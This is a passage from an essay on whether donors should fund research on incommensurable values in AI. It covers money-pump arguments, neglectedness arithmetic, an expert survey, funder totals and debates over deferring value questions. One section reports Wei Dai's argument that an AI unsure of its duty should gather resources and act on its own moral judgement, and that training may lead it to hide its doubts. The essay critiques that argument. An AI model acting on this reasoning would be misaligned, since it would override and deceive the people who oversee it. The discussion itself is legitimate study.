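The traditional argument that preferences must be complete is that missing preferences can lead people to give something up for nothing. A money pump is a series of trades that a person is willing to make but that leaves her worse off by her own standards. Suppose she holds 11 units of value 1 and has no preference between them and another option, B, so she may swap. She also has no preference between B and 10 units of value 1, so she may swap again, which leaves her with one unit fewer than she started with. Broome's student, who turns down a safe route to Britain and then takes a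 risky one, makes the same kind of mistake.

Nothing forces her to make the second trade, so a swindler couldn't count on it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to close this gap in the argument with a principle of precaution. Roughly, she shouldn't make a choice that might leave her with something worse than she could have now and can't leave her with anything better. He then constructs four choices, which the example's numbers can illustrate. The worse version of B gives 3.8 units of each value instead of 4.

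| Choice | If she accepts | If she declines | What precaution tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets 10 units of value 1 | Goes to choice 2 | Accept, because she might otherwise end up with 9 |
| 2 | Gets 9 units of value 1 | Goes to choice 3 | Either, because she doesn't rank 9 against B |
| 3 | Gets B | Goes to choice 4 | Accept, because she might otherwise end up with the worse B |
| 4 | Gets the worse B | Keeps 11 units of value 1 | Either, because she doesn't rank them |

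She works backwards from choice 4. At choice 3 she would accept B, so she can't expect to reach the 11 units. Declining at choice 1 would therefore leave her with 9 units or B, and neither is better than 10. She accepts the 10 units at once, although she could have kept 11 by declining every offer.

The obvious answer is that she should decline every offer, since she knows all four choices in advance and can plan to keep what she has. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions, and argues that a crucial one here is probably false. Gustafsson's argument assumes, for example, that only the options still open to her should affect what she chooses. If she may also consider what she has already turned down, she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has rejected.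 In the two-trade case, she will then refuse to swap B for 10 units after giving up 11 for it.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Why not subagents* call this policy the Caprice Rule and say that an agent following it also has to look ahead. In the four-choice case, she hasn't rejected anything when she is offered the 10 units, so she needs to see that she could finish with 11. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent compares its available plans. The rule is meant to ensure that nobody can force the agent into a sure loss and that it never accepts one voluntarily. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, using the example of a series of choices between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari.

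Gustafsson objects that a rejected option is a sunk cost, so once the 11 units are gone, they shouldn't affect whether she prefers B or 10. But the policy doesn't require her to prefer either one. It only determines which she takes when she has no preference, and it never makes her choose something she likes less. She would otherwise have to pick arbitrarily, so she loses nothing by considering the options she rejected. Francis and Gustafsson themselves say that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

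The policy does require the agent to remember its earlier choices. An AI agent that began each task with no record of earlier ones might turn down 11 units on Monday and accept 10 on Tuesday. Two copies of one agent might do the same between them if they couldn't see each other's decisions. The money-pump argument is weak as a proof that preferences must be complete, but it identifies a way agents with incomplete preferences can fail, which researchers could test for.

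### A donor's decision and a developer's

The objections don't show that people can ignore incommensurability. Even if they did, and a donor could treat every choice as one between commensurable values, research on the subject could still have value, because a developer who makes the same assumption has to give the system a number for each trade-off. Wang's car engineers already act as though safety and comfort had an exchange rate, and they still have to tune the weights.

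Averaging over the possible rates doesn't avoid the choice. Suppose 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are equally likely to be the correct rate, and A gives 8.5 units of value 1. Measured in units of value 1, B is worth 9 on average, so B wins. Measured in units of value 2, A is worth about 8.9 on average and B about 8.2, so A wins. The developer has to decide how to average, and she can't work that out from the belief that there is a correct rate.

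A developer might hope to learn the rate from people's choices, but people who supply the usual training data have to state a preference. In one version of the model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a person who has to choose between competing goods weighs them at a rate drawn at random. She may be fully rational, but her answers look like those of someone who reasons imperfectly. If her rates were spread evenly from 0.5 to 2, for example, she would choose A at 10 over B two-thirds of the time. A developer who assumed a single correct rate would conclude that she preferred A and made a mistake in the other third of her answers, and would therefore miss the evidence against commensurability.

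A donor convinced that exact rates exist might reasonably prefer to fund research on finding them, or on who should set the weights. Some of that work would go ahead even if nobody had mentioned incommensurability. The failure of the two objections also doesn't show that McCay's proposal deserves money. If the acceptable ranges are narrow, hard choices will be rare, and a developer who picks any rate within them will seldom do much harm.

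## Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists use three criteria to judge whether a problem is worth spending money on: importance, tractability and neglectedness. A real problem may be a poor choice because solving it would achieve little, because nobody knows how to make progress on it, or because so many people already work on it that one more would add almost nothing. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each criterion units.

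- Importance is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent added to the resources going into it.
- Neglectedness is the percentage that one extra dollar adds to those resources.

When we multiply the three, the percentages cancel:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

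A researcher can use a year of her work as the unit instead of a dollar. She should also consider how good she would be at the work, because 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median.

The formula is true whatever the numbers are, so it isn't evidence that neglected problems deserve more money. It only lists the quantities to estimate, and for research the hardest of these is tractability. Estimating how much of a problem a doubled budget would solve requires a fair idea of what the money would buy, which is most of what the estimate was meant to find out. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that when a problem needs new techniques, the tractability score is usually a judgement call, ideally based on a survey of experts.

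"Good done" also has to be a single quantity. 80,000 Hours treats cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01% as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life each year, and warns that such exchange rates are extremely uncertain. Someone who doubts an exact rate exists would have to enter a range. Comparing two fields that reduce the same risk avoids this problem.

### Diminishing returns

People usually take the best opportunities in a field first, so each additional dollar tends to do less good than the one before. A donor therefore needs to know the marginal value of research, which is the good done by the next dollar. This may be far below the average, even in a field with a strong record, if little worth funding remains.

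Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group, explains why returns to research might be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. Suppose a field contains thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten would cost about $10,000 each to solve, ten $100,000 each and ten $1m each. If researchers start with the easy ones, the first ten solutions cost $100,000 in total, the next ten $1m and the last ten $10m. Each tenfold increase in spending buys about ten more solutions, and each doubling buys about three.

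For the logarithmic rule to work, the difficulty of the problems must vary enormously, the benefits must have little to do with the difficulty, and no single discovery can dwarf the rest. Researchers don't have to know in advance which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, they work on a hundred problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, whereas under the rule it would fall by a factor of 2. He suspects that the slower decline is partly an artefact of the model, in which researchers eventually run out of problems.

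Real cases fit the logarithmic rule loosely. The number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while resources for drug research grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt points out that logarithmic returns would produce exactly this pattern, though other obstacles may also have slowed the drug companies. He expects returns to be better than the rule predicts when a field is very new, and worse when it is nearly finished. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors to various fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Incommensurability research is very new, so a donor has less reason to trust the rule for it than for most fields.

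### Two invented fields

Suppose a donor has $1m and two fields to choose from. Field A is large and established, like most technical AI safety work, and Field B is tiny, like incommensurability research. All the numbers are invented.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in catastrophe risk from solving it | 5 percentage points | 0.5 points |
| Share of the problem that each doubling of funds solves | 10% | 5% |
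| Existing funds | $300m | $1m |
| Doublings that the next $1m buys | 0.0048 | 1 |
| Cut in risk from the next $1m | 0.0024 points | 0.025 points |

Each doubling of A's funds cuts the risk by 10% of 5 points, or 0.5 points. The next million adds only a third of one per cent to those funds, which is 0.0048 of a doubling, so it cuts the risk by 0.0024 points. The same million doubles B's funds and cuts the risk by 5% of 0.5 points, or 0.025 points.

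B comes out about ten times better, even though A would be twenty times better if the two had equal budgets. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, A would get about 26.4 and B about 28.8. 80,000 Hours would consider this a close call, as it does any gap of three points or less, and it has reasonable confidence only in a gap of four or more.

The result also depends heavily on B's budget. If B has more money than the donor thinks, and doubling its budget still solves 5% of the problem, B's advantage soon disappears.

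| B's existing funds | Cut in risk from B's next $1m |
|---|---|
| $1m | 0.025 points |
| $3m | 0.010 points |
| $10m | 0.0034 points |
| $15m | 0.0023 points |
| $300m | 0.00012 points |

B falls behind A once its funds reach about $14.5m. The fields would also be roughly level if either of the other inputs were a tenfold overestimate, so that solving B cut the risk by only 0.05 points or doubling its funds solved only 0.5% of the problem. Nobody has the evidence to rule out errors that large for incommensurability research. A donor who expects other researchers to keep AI systems correctable anyway should put B's importance well below 0.5 points.

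The logarithmic rule gives absurd results for very small budgets. If B had only $1,000, the next $1 million would amount to about ten doublings and solve half the problem. If B had nothing, the first dollar would do infinite good.

Even for ordinary budgets, the choice of curve can decide which field ranks higher. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. In 2021, however, it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, on which the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375. On a logarithmic curve, a field's next dollar is 300 times as valuable if the field has 1/300 of the money. On the flatter curve, it is only about 8.5 times as valuable, which isn't enough to overcome A's twentyfold advantage at equal budgets. On a square-root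 curve, it would be about 17 times as valuable, and A would still be slightly ahead.

This supports the complaint in the essay *Against neglectedness* that 80,000 Hours' framework puts too much weight on how little money a problem receives. It doesn't show that the flatter curve is right for Field B, because GiveWell's grants may be a poor guide to research.

### When a small budget misleads

80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only if other people have neglected the problem for bad reasons. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether strictly incommensurable options exist, and a funder might reasonably conclude that another million dollars won't settle the question. That would be a good reason not to fund the philosophical debate, but it matters less for an engineering project such as an agent that flags a choice when acceptable weights conflict.

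The subject may also be neglected for bad reasons. Effective altruists try to compare everything on one scale, which leaves them poorly placed to notice a problem with doing so. Technical researchers may overlook the subject because they seldom examine the values built into their work. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, discusses a selection of prominent experimental papers on alignment and notes that none of their abstracts identifies any assumption as ethical or normative. He accepts that only a comprehensive review could show how common this is. If he is right, researchers could be neglecting questions about values because of their training and habits, in which case the neglect is not evidence of how much the answers matter.

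A well-chosen narrow field tends to look better than a broad one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which will seem more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part. The comparison of A and B could mislead a donor in the same way. Suppose A includes a promising specialism that receives $10m of the $300m and accounts for 0.5 of the 5 points, with each doubling still solving 10% of it. The next million spent there would cut the risk by about 0.007 points, nearly three times the figure for A as a whole. B would still be ahead, but by less than four to one. A fair comparison would set incommensurability research against the most promising small specialisms in AI safety, such as a particular method of monitoring agents.

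The donor also has to use one definition of the field throughout. If she measures importance by everything that could go wrong with an AI system's values, she can't measure neglectedness by counting only the money going to people who use the word "incommensurability". Engineers optimising for several objectives, philosophers paid by universities and company staff who write rules for a model's behaviour all do related work. So do researchers training agents to have no preference about shutdown. The US Department of Defense has a project on recognising commanders' hard choices, and its budget could be large for such a small field.

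80,000 Hours normally counts only the people and money aimed directly at a problem. It then lowers the tractability score if others are already making progress indirectly, since they will have tried many of the promising ideas. A donor could equally add the related work to the budget, but if she did neither, she would overestimate B. The $1m is also partly a convention, because 80,000 Hours assumes that at least that much is going towards any problem unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise. A donor who uses this default learns nothing about the field from the figure.

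### A survey of experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) produced the best available ranking of AI safety research in *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area.

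Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10bn in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10m or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement, multiplied the two averages and ranked the 76 areas that at least three people had rated on both.

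"Manage conflicts between different values" ranked 10th. The table compares it with the other four areas in its category, which covers choosing values and building them into AI, and with two areas from outside that category.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Product | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Manage conflicts between different values | 10 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 4 |
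| Pluralistic value alignment | 19 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4 |
| Better tests of which values a model encodes | 21 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 15.9 | 4 |
| Basic research on putting values into models | 30 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 14.9 | 4 |
| Justify value choices for alignment | 37 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 4 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 10 |

Ranking 10th, ahead of most work on interpretability and security, could give McCay's supporters some encouragement, but only four people rated the area. If a fifth had answered "neutral" to both statements, the product would have fallen to just under 16 and the area would have come 20th. Respondents chose which categories to rate according to their expertise, so the same four people probably rated all five areas about values, and they may well work on such questions themselves. Agent oversight has firmer support, because nine people rated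 it and their ratings were among the five most consistent in the survey.

Decision theory's lower rank is also relevant, because some work on incommensurability is decision theory. The ten people who rated that area were, on average, only slightly above neutral about what $10m could achieve. Respondents generally preferred practical evaluation to theory, so a test of how models handle hard choices would probably have appealed to them more than a paper on whether "better" is vague.

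Managing conflicts between values also covers much more than incommensurability. The description shown to respondents mentioned optimising several objectives at once and frameworks for deliberation. Wang argues that the usual ways of optimising several objectives can't identify incommensurable options, so respondents may have endorsed methods he considers part of the problem. A project on settling disagreements between groups of users would also fit the description, even if everyone involved could rank every option.

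Some of the topics closest to value incommensurability were not ranked. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop all six areas under fairness and all five under ethics because too few people rated them. These included "reconciling multiple fairness definitions", the subject of Goodman's main example, and "ethical decision-making frameworks". Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% were mainly experts in machine learning or computer science, so the gap reflects who answered more than what the missing areas are worth.

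The multiplied scores look more exact than they are. The answers have an order, but the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" needn't equal the distance from "neutral" to "agree". If one area is rated 5 and 3 and another is rated 4 and 4, the second scores higher, by 16 to 15. If "strongly agree" counted as 6 instead of 5, the first would score higher, by 18 to 16, with the same answers. The ratings also measure how firmly people agree that a benefit would be significant, so a modest benefit they are certain of can be rated higher than an enormous one they are unsure about.

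O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how neglected each area was. Their tractability question partly covers this, because an extra $10m should achieve less in a crowded area than in an empty one, so multiplying their scores by a separate neglectedness score would count some of it twice. The $10m figure is also too large to be very useful for a tiny field. A donor can't learn from it what the first $50,000 would do, and ten times Field B's existing budget might be more than its researchers could sensibly spend in two years. Slower work, such as a philosophical account of hard choices, is at a further disadvantage.

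For a longtermist, the survey's biggest limitation may be its definition of severe harm, under which a research area that prevents a disaster with 200 deaths can score as highly as one that prevents extinction. The survey is also old for this field, since respondents finished it before most of today's AI agents existed. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. Based on those results, they advise funders with less than $10m to support tests of dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and testbeds for groups of agents, but leave out conflicts between values despite that area's rank.

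### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations) in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track for more than $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025.

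Other figures for Coefficient's giving differ, partly because they cover different things. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform for charitable funding, puts the 2025 total at $409m, made up of $324m from Coefficient's AI fund and $85m from a fund for global catastrophic risks, a category broader than AI. Coefficient's public list of grants is also incomplete. It omits, for example, the $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant.

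Manifund also describes the $1bn for 2026 as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include biosecurity. Coefficient reports biosecurity separately, at $30m in 2024, $65m in 2025 and more than $150m by September 2026. Coefficient's AI totals are therefore the better guide to how crowded AI safety is.

The digest, last updated on 1 November 2026, gives these estimates for the next largest funders.

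| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |

Several of these funding figures are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, and the foundation hasn't published a list of the grants. Longview has taken down the page with its $200m target. Macroscopic's $100m is an upper limit for everything it funds, including animal welfare.

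Including Coefficient and the smaller funders, the digest's estimates total roughly $1.85bn for 2026, compared with about $570m for 2025. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Governments also contribute. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has assembled £27m for alignment research with partners including OpenAI and Microsoft, and chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications.

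This new money makes small fields more attractive by comparison. If Field A's funds grew from $300m to $1bn and each doubling still solved 10% of the problem, its next million would cut the risk by only 0.0007 points, down from 0.0024. But with so much money available, someone else is also more likely to fund Field B. 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. Urgency is a separate matter, which the three criteria don't measure well.

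Coefficient says that its main constraint is staff time. A grantmaker there who works on a small, strange proposal has less time for one that could use $20m. The formula should therefore measure the good done per extra hour of her time rather than per extra dollar. By that measure, a $25,000 philosophy project may score poorly even if it does a lot of good per dollar. Funders set up for small grants have less of this problem. BlueDot Impact, for example, makes grants of up to $20,000 for AI safety or biosecurity work and takes about five days to decide.

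Neither Coefficient nor Manifund mentions incommensurability or conflicts between values when describing grants in these two publications. The closest topic is "positive moralities", one item on a long list of priorities for Jaan Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is weak evidence that nobody has funded such work, because Manifund's Trace database lists more than 4,900 AI safety grants, nearly all too small or obscure to appear in a digest. A relevant project could also easily have a title about decision theory, pluralism or AI character.

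### What conceptual work costs

The Corrigibility Research Fund gives a better idea of what a small, conceptual field would need. A corrigible AI system is one that helps people notice its flaws, correct it and shut it down. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Max Harms, who manages the fund as a volunteer, promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for 2026. He argues there that nearly all AI safety funding goes to evaluations, interpretability and control (methods meant to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), while very few people work on alignment itself. Harms has an interest in saying so, and Coefficient's $160m for Resolution makes "nearly all" hard to accept for 2026, but corrigibility does seem to receive very little.

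*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* lists eight grants totalling $132,000, ranging from $1,500 to $35,000. More than 100 people applied, asking for about $2.5m. The largest grant funds an attempt to train models to be corrigible and a benchmark of corrigible behaviour that combines multiple-choice questions with realistic simulated tasks. The benchmark is similar to the one McCay wants for incommensurable values. Another grant gives $20,000 to a philosophy graduate and an economist who specialises in decision theory for eight weeks of work on a mathematical definition of corrigibility. At that rate of $1,250 per person per week, $1m would pay for about fifteen years of one person's work.

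These prices are probably too low. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms reports that the median request was $25,000 and the mean about $30,000. But he had told applicants to expect no more than about $35,000, and 21 of them asked for roughly that much. Grantees may also have a salary or other grants. The computing power for a serious experiment with the strongest models could cost far more.

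Suitable applicants may be harder to find than money. On first reading, Harms thought about 10% of the applications were very promising and another 15% promising. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or mathematical formalisation, which he considers among the most useful things anyone could do for corrigibility. A fund for incommensurability research would need people with similar skills to work on an even less familiar subject. If it attracted only three or four good proposals, most of Field B's hypothetical million would go unspent, and the field would not achieve the 0.025 points.

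A donor could still learn a lot from a grant of $20,000 to $35,000. It would probably let a researcher test whether some current models give consistent answers when they are allowed to say that neither option is better. 80,000 Hours considers this kind of information a reason in itself to try neglected problems, since a problem nobody has worked on may turn out to be easier than expected. Harms also values small grants for their effect on careers. If $25,000 persuades someone to work on alignment instead of making AI more capable, he thinks the career change matters far more than the project.

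## Whether questions about values can wait

A donor who thinks incommensurability research deserves a small grant still has to decide when to make it. Many alignment researchers would tell her to wait. They think developers should first build AI systems that reliably try to do what people want, and that people can then work out what is worth wanting with much better help than they have now.

### The case for delay

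Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now heads the Alignment Research Center, defended postponing questions about values in a long online exchange in 2018. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, took a similar view. Their main critic was Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the philosophical problems AI raises. The case for delay depends on four premises.

1. If an AI with bad goals takes over, nobody will be able to act on good answers to questions about value.
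2. An AI that is trying to help will realise that people are unsure what they value. It will help them think, and until they have finished it will avoid drastic steps that they couldn't reverse.
3. The people in charge will want to think carefully, and will have the time and safety to do it.
4. Thinking done with the help of advanced AI will be so much better that most of today's work won't matter.

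Shah expected a well-motivated AI to see fairly easily that it should help in this way. Christiano added that people don't need to know how to deliberate about their values until they start deliberating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives an example where waiting is clearly sensible. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today will help patients only in the years before that happens.

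Effective altruists often use the term "long reflection" for a period of careful thought about values. Humanity, by then safe from extinction and takeover, would take as long as it needed to settle what matters before doing anything permanent, such as colonising other galaxies. People could wait until then to answer questions such as whether justice and efficiency share a common measure.

Christiano also roughly estimated a more than one-in-three chance that AI would far exceed human ability within about 20 years, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. Together, these estimates imply an expected loss of roughly 0.3% of that value per year. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

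Even these numbers don't imply that nobody should work on values. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to have about ten people working on AI's motives for every one working on changes in values. Dai guessed that the actual numbers were about twenty and zero, so by Christiano's ratio two people should already have been working on values. Christiano also accepted that a problem can be less urgent overall and still be the better choice for the next researcher.

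### Keeping the options open

Waiting is safe only if AI systems avoid irreversible mistakes in the meantime, and Dai pointed out that they can't recognise such mistakes without some idea of what matters. Nobody can undo every effect of an action, so "reversible" has to mean that people can recover whatever was valuable. In Dai's example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might want to spend everything on stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonisation, and would see any other use of the resources as a permanent loss.

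Shah replied that an AI wouldn't need an exact definition. A good employee knows which decisions to take to the manager, and an AI could likewise ask before doing anything people would find crazy. Developers could extend its powers gradually, and people could think carefully before approving big changes.

This seems workable for familiar decisions, but it is harder for new ones, where neither the employee nor the manager has a precedent. Incommensurable values make this worse. Suppose an agent has to ask whenever a plan would be a serious loss on any acceptable weighting of values. How much it asks about then depends on the range of acceptable weightings, from very little if the range is narrow to almost everything if it is very wide. Somebody has to choose a provisional range before the long reflection begins, so a small part of the work on values can't wait, even if the case for delay is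 otherwise right.

### Choices that last

Value lock-in is a state in which no one can change the values that govern the future, and it could happen even if AI is obedient. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and uses it to replace its whole AI workforce for ever. Rival powers could use AI to enforce a treaty that both later regret. Religious believers could alter their own minds, and their children's, to make their faith almost impossible to shake. The first group to reach another star system might hold it indefinitely, because defending a star system seems easier than attacking one.

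Some chances to prevent this will close early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. They suggest agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without wide approval, so that people can deliberate with AI help before anyone claims other star systems. They also point out that people who stay in charge will depend partly on what they already know, and may ignore good advice they dislike.

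Most of these examples are about who holds power, so a donor who finds them frightening has a better reason to fund work on treaties or on preventing coups than on the theory of value. AI companies' design choices look much less permanent, since the companies replace their models every few months and a trade-off built into a 2026 model won't bind anyone in 2030.

Such a trade-off could still persist indirectly. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects that people will soon have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. If the reviewing model always trades honesty against kindness at the same rate, it will reward its successors for doing the same, even though nobody chose that rate for them. Researchers could measure this effect by training a series of small models on one another's judgements.

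### The people who would do the reflecting

Dai also doubted that people's values would survive the arrival of a well-meaning AI. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and he saw no reason to expect human moral judgement to be more reliable. An AI might give people power faster than they could learn to use it well, or offer them pleasures they couldn't resist. It might also try to find helpful moral arguments but produce ones that were very persuasive and wrong.

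Dai thought the existential risk from this kind of corruption was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within about 20 years. He offered little support for the figure, and Christiano asked him for a positive argument. Christiano thought people could protect their values by keeping their reflection separate from economic and military competition. In the extreme version, someone would think in seclusion, on their own schedule, and take control of their resources when they were ready.

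Christiano thought a bigger obstacle was that most people don't care whether their values drift. If he is right, a better theory of values would achieve little, because few people would use it. But this indifference also weakens the case for delay, which assumes that the people in charge will want to reflect. Shah admitted that he was very pessimistic that an AI would do much philosophy for operators who saw no need for it.

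Shah hoped instead that society would agree to be cautious. Dai asked why the same hope didn't make alignment research less urgent, since people could also agree to stop AI development until they had solved alignment. Shah answered that it is easier to restrain a technology people haven't begun to use than to interrupt one already in use. The distinction is fair, but it requires people to agree on limits before the technology exists. People might once have said the same about AI, as Dai pointed out, and they did not agree to stop developing it.

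### Obedience and good philosophy

In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai argued that training an AI to be aligned may make it a worse philosopher. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a competent one should be unsure about this. For example, if moral facts exist regardless of what anyone wants, an AI might have a duty to follow them even when people object. An AI that took this possibility seriously couldn't be certain that it ought to do what people want. Dai thinks such an AI should gather useful resources and try to avoid moral disasters until it has worked out what is right.

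Developers don't want that, so their training will tend to discourage the reasoning that leads to it. The AI might come to deny that moral facts exist, or keep its doubts to itself.

One reader replied that developers could divide the functions among different systems. One would do philosophical research without acting on it, another would use that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others would only follow instructions. The reader wasn't sure whether some version of the conflict would remain.

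Separating the functions makes it less likely that an AI philosopher will act on its own conclusions. But the conclusions may still be poor, because developers have to train the research system on somebody's opinion of what makes a good argument. If raters reward a model for staying neutral on controversial moral questions, it may learn to call every controversial choice incommensurable, even when one option is better on every acceptable weighting. If a donor later asked it whether incommensurable options exist, its answer would reflect what the raters rewarded more than whether such options exist.

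Dai's argument also has a gap. An AI that is unsure whether it should defer to people can still defer, and the possibility that it is mistaken is a reason to let them overrule it. Dai would say that people are poor philosophers too, and that a more competent system would struggle to justify accepting corrections it thought were wrong. He is unsure how much weight to give his argument, but it is at least a reason not to assume that an obedient AI will also be a good adviser on ethics.

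### What alignment leaves undone

Companies mostly train models to do users' tasks well, because customers pay for this and raters can judge a poem or a piece of code far more easily than a plan for a just society. Even if these models worked perfectly, people could still use them to fight wars, entrench dictators or create digital minds that suffer. Intent alignment would remove one way the future could go badly, but the other ways would still depend on what people instruct the models to do.

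In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill argues on similar grounds for widening the movement's work. He believes that the AI-related problems outside technical alignment and biological risk are together at least as important as those two. He suggests that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones for now, rising to 30% or more, and that at least half should see these as causes they might move into within a few years. He compares these areas with AI takeover and biological risk around 2014, when there was plenty to discuss but few places to work.

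He doesn't derive the percentages from anything, and they would leave few people for a narrow topic. If the eleven areas on his list outside the traditional ones shared the 15% equally, which he doesn't recommend, AI character would get about 1.4% of the movement's people, and incommensurability would be one of several subjects within AI character.

Questions about AI character are more urgent than most questions about values, because companies are already writing the principles that their models follow. Those companies need to decide what a model should do when two principles conflict.

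### Short timelines

It is very uncertain when AI could take over this work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on it than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, which estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

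Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have shifted a lot in a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the project pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034 at the end of December 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its dates for automated coding forward by more than a year. Less than three months before the November update, even the member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

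Outsiders also disagree with the new dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen that year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. The METR report is hard to check because the public version leaves out some of its key findings, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

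If the short timelines are right, research on values has less time to help, but it may also be needed more. Suppose, using invented dates, that a developer will decide in the middle of 2028 how its systems should handle conflicts between values, and that AI could answer the underlying question in 2029. A one-year project starting in January 2027 would finish in time to help, but a three-year project would not. If both dates come a year earlier, the one-year project is also too late, and only work that takes less than about six months can help. However, the developer would also be deciding sooner and with less thought, and might make a choice that nobody could change later.

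Short timelines also raise the value of the other work a researcher could do. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Anyone who agrees would find it hard to justify moving a good alignment researcher to the theory of value. A moral philosopher who could contribute little to technical alignment would give up much less by working on it.

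A pause in AI development would help conceptual work that takes a long time, provided the pause delayed the important decisions. It would also delay the AI systems that were supposed to make that work unnecessary.

### Handing the questions to AI

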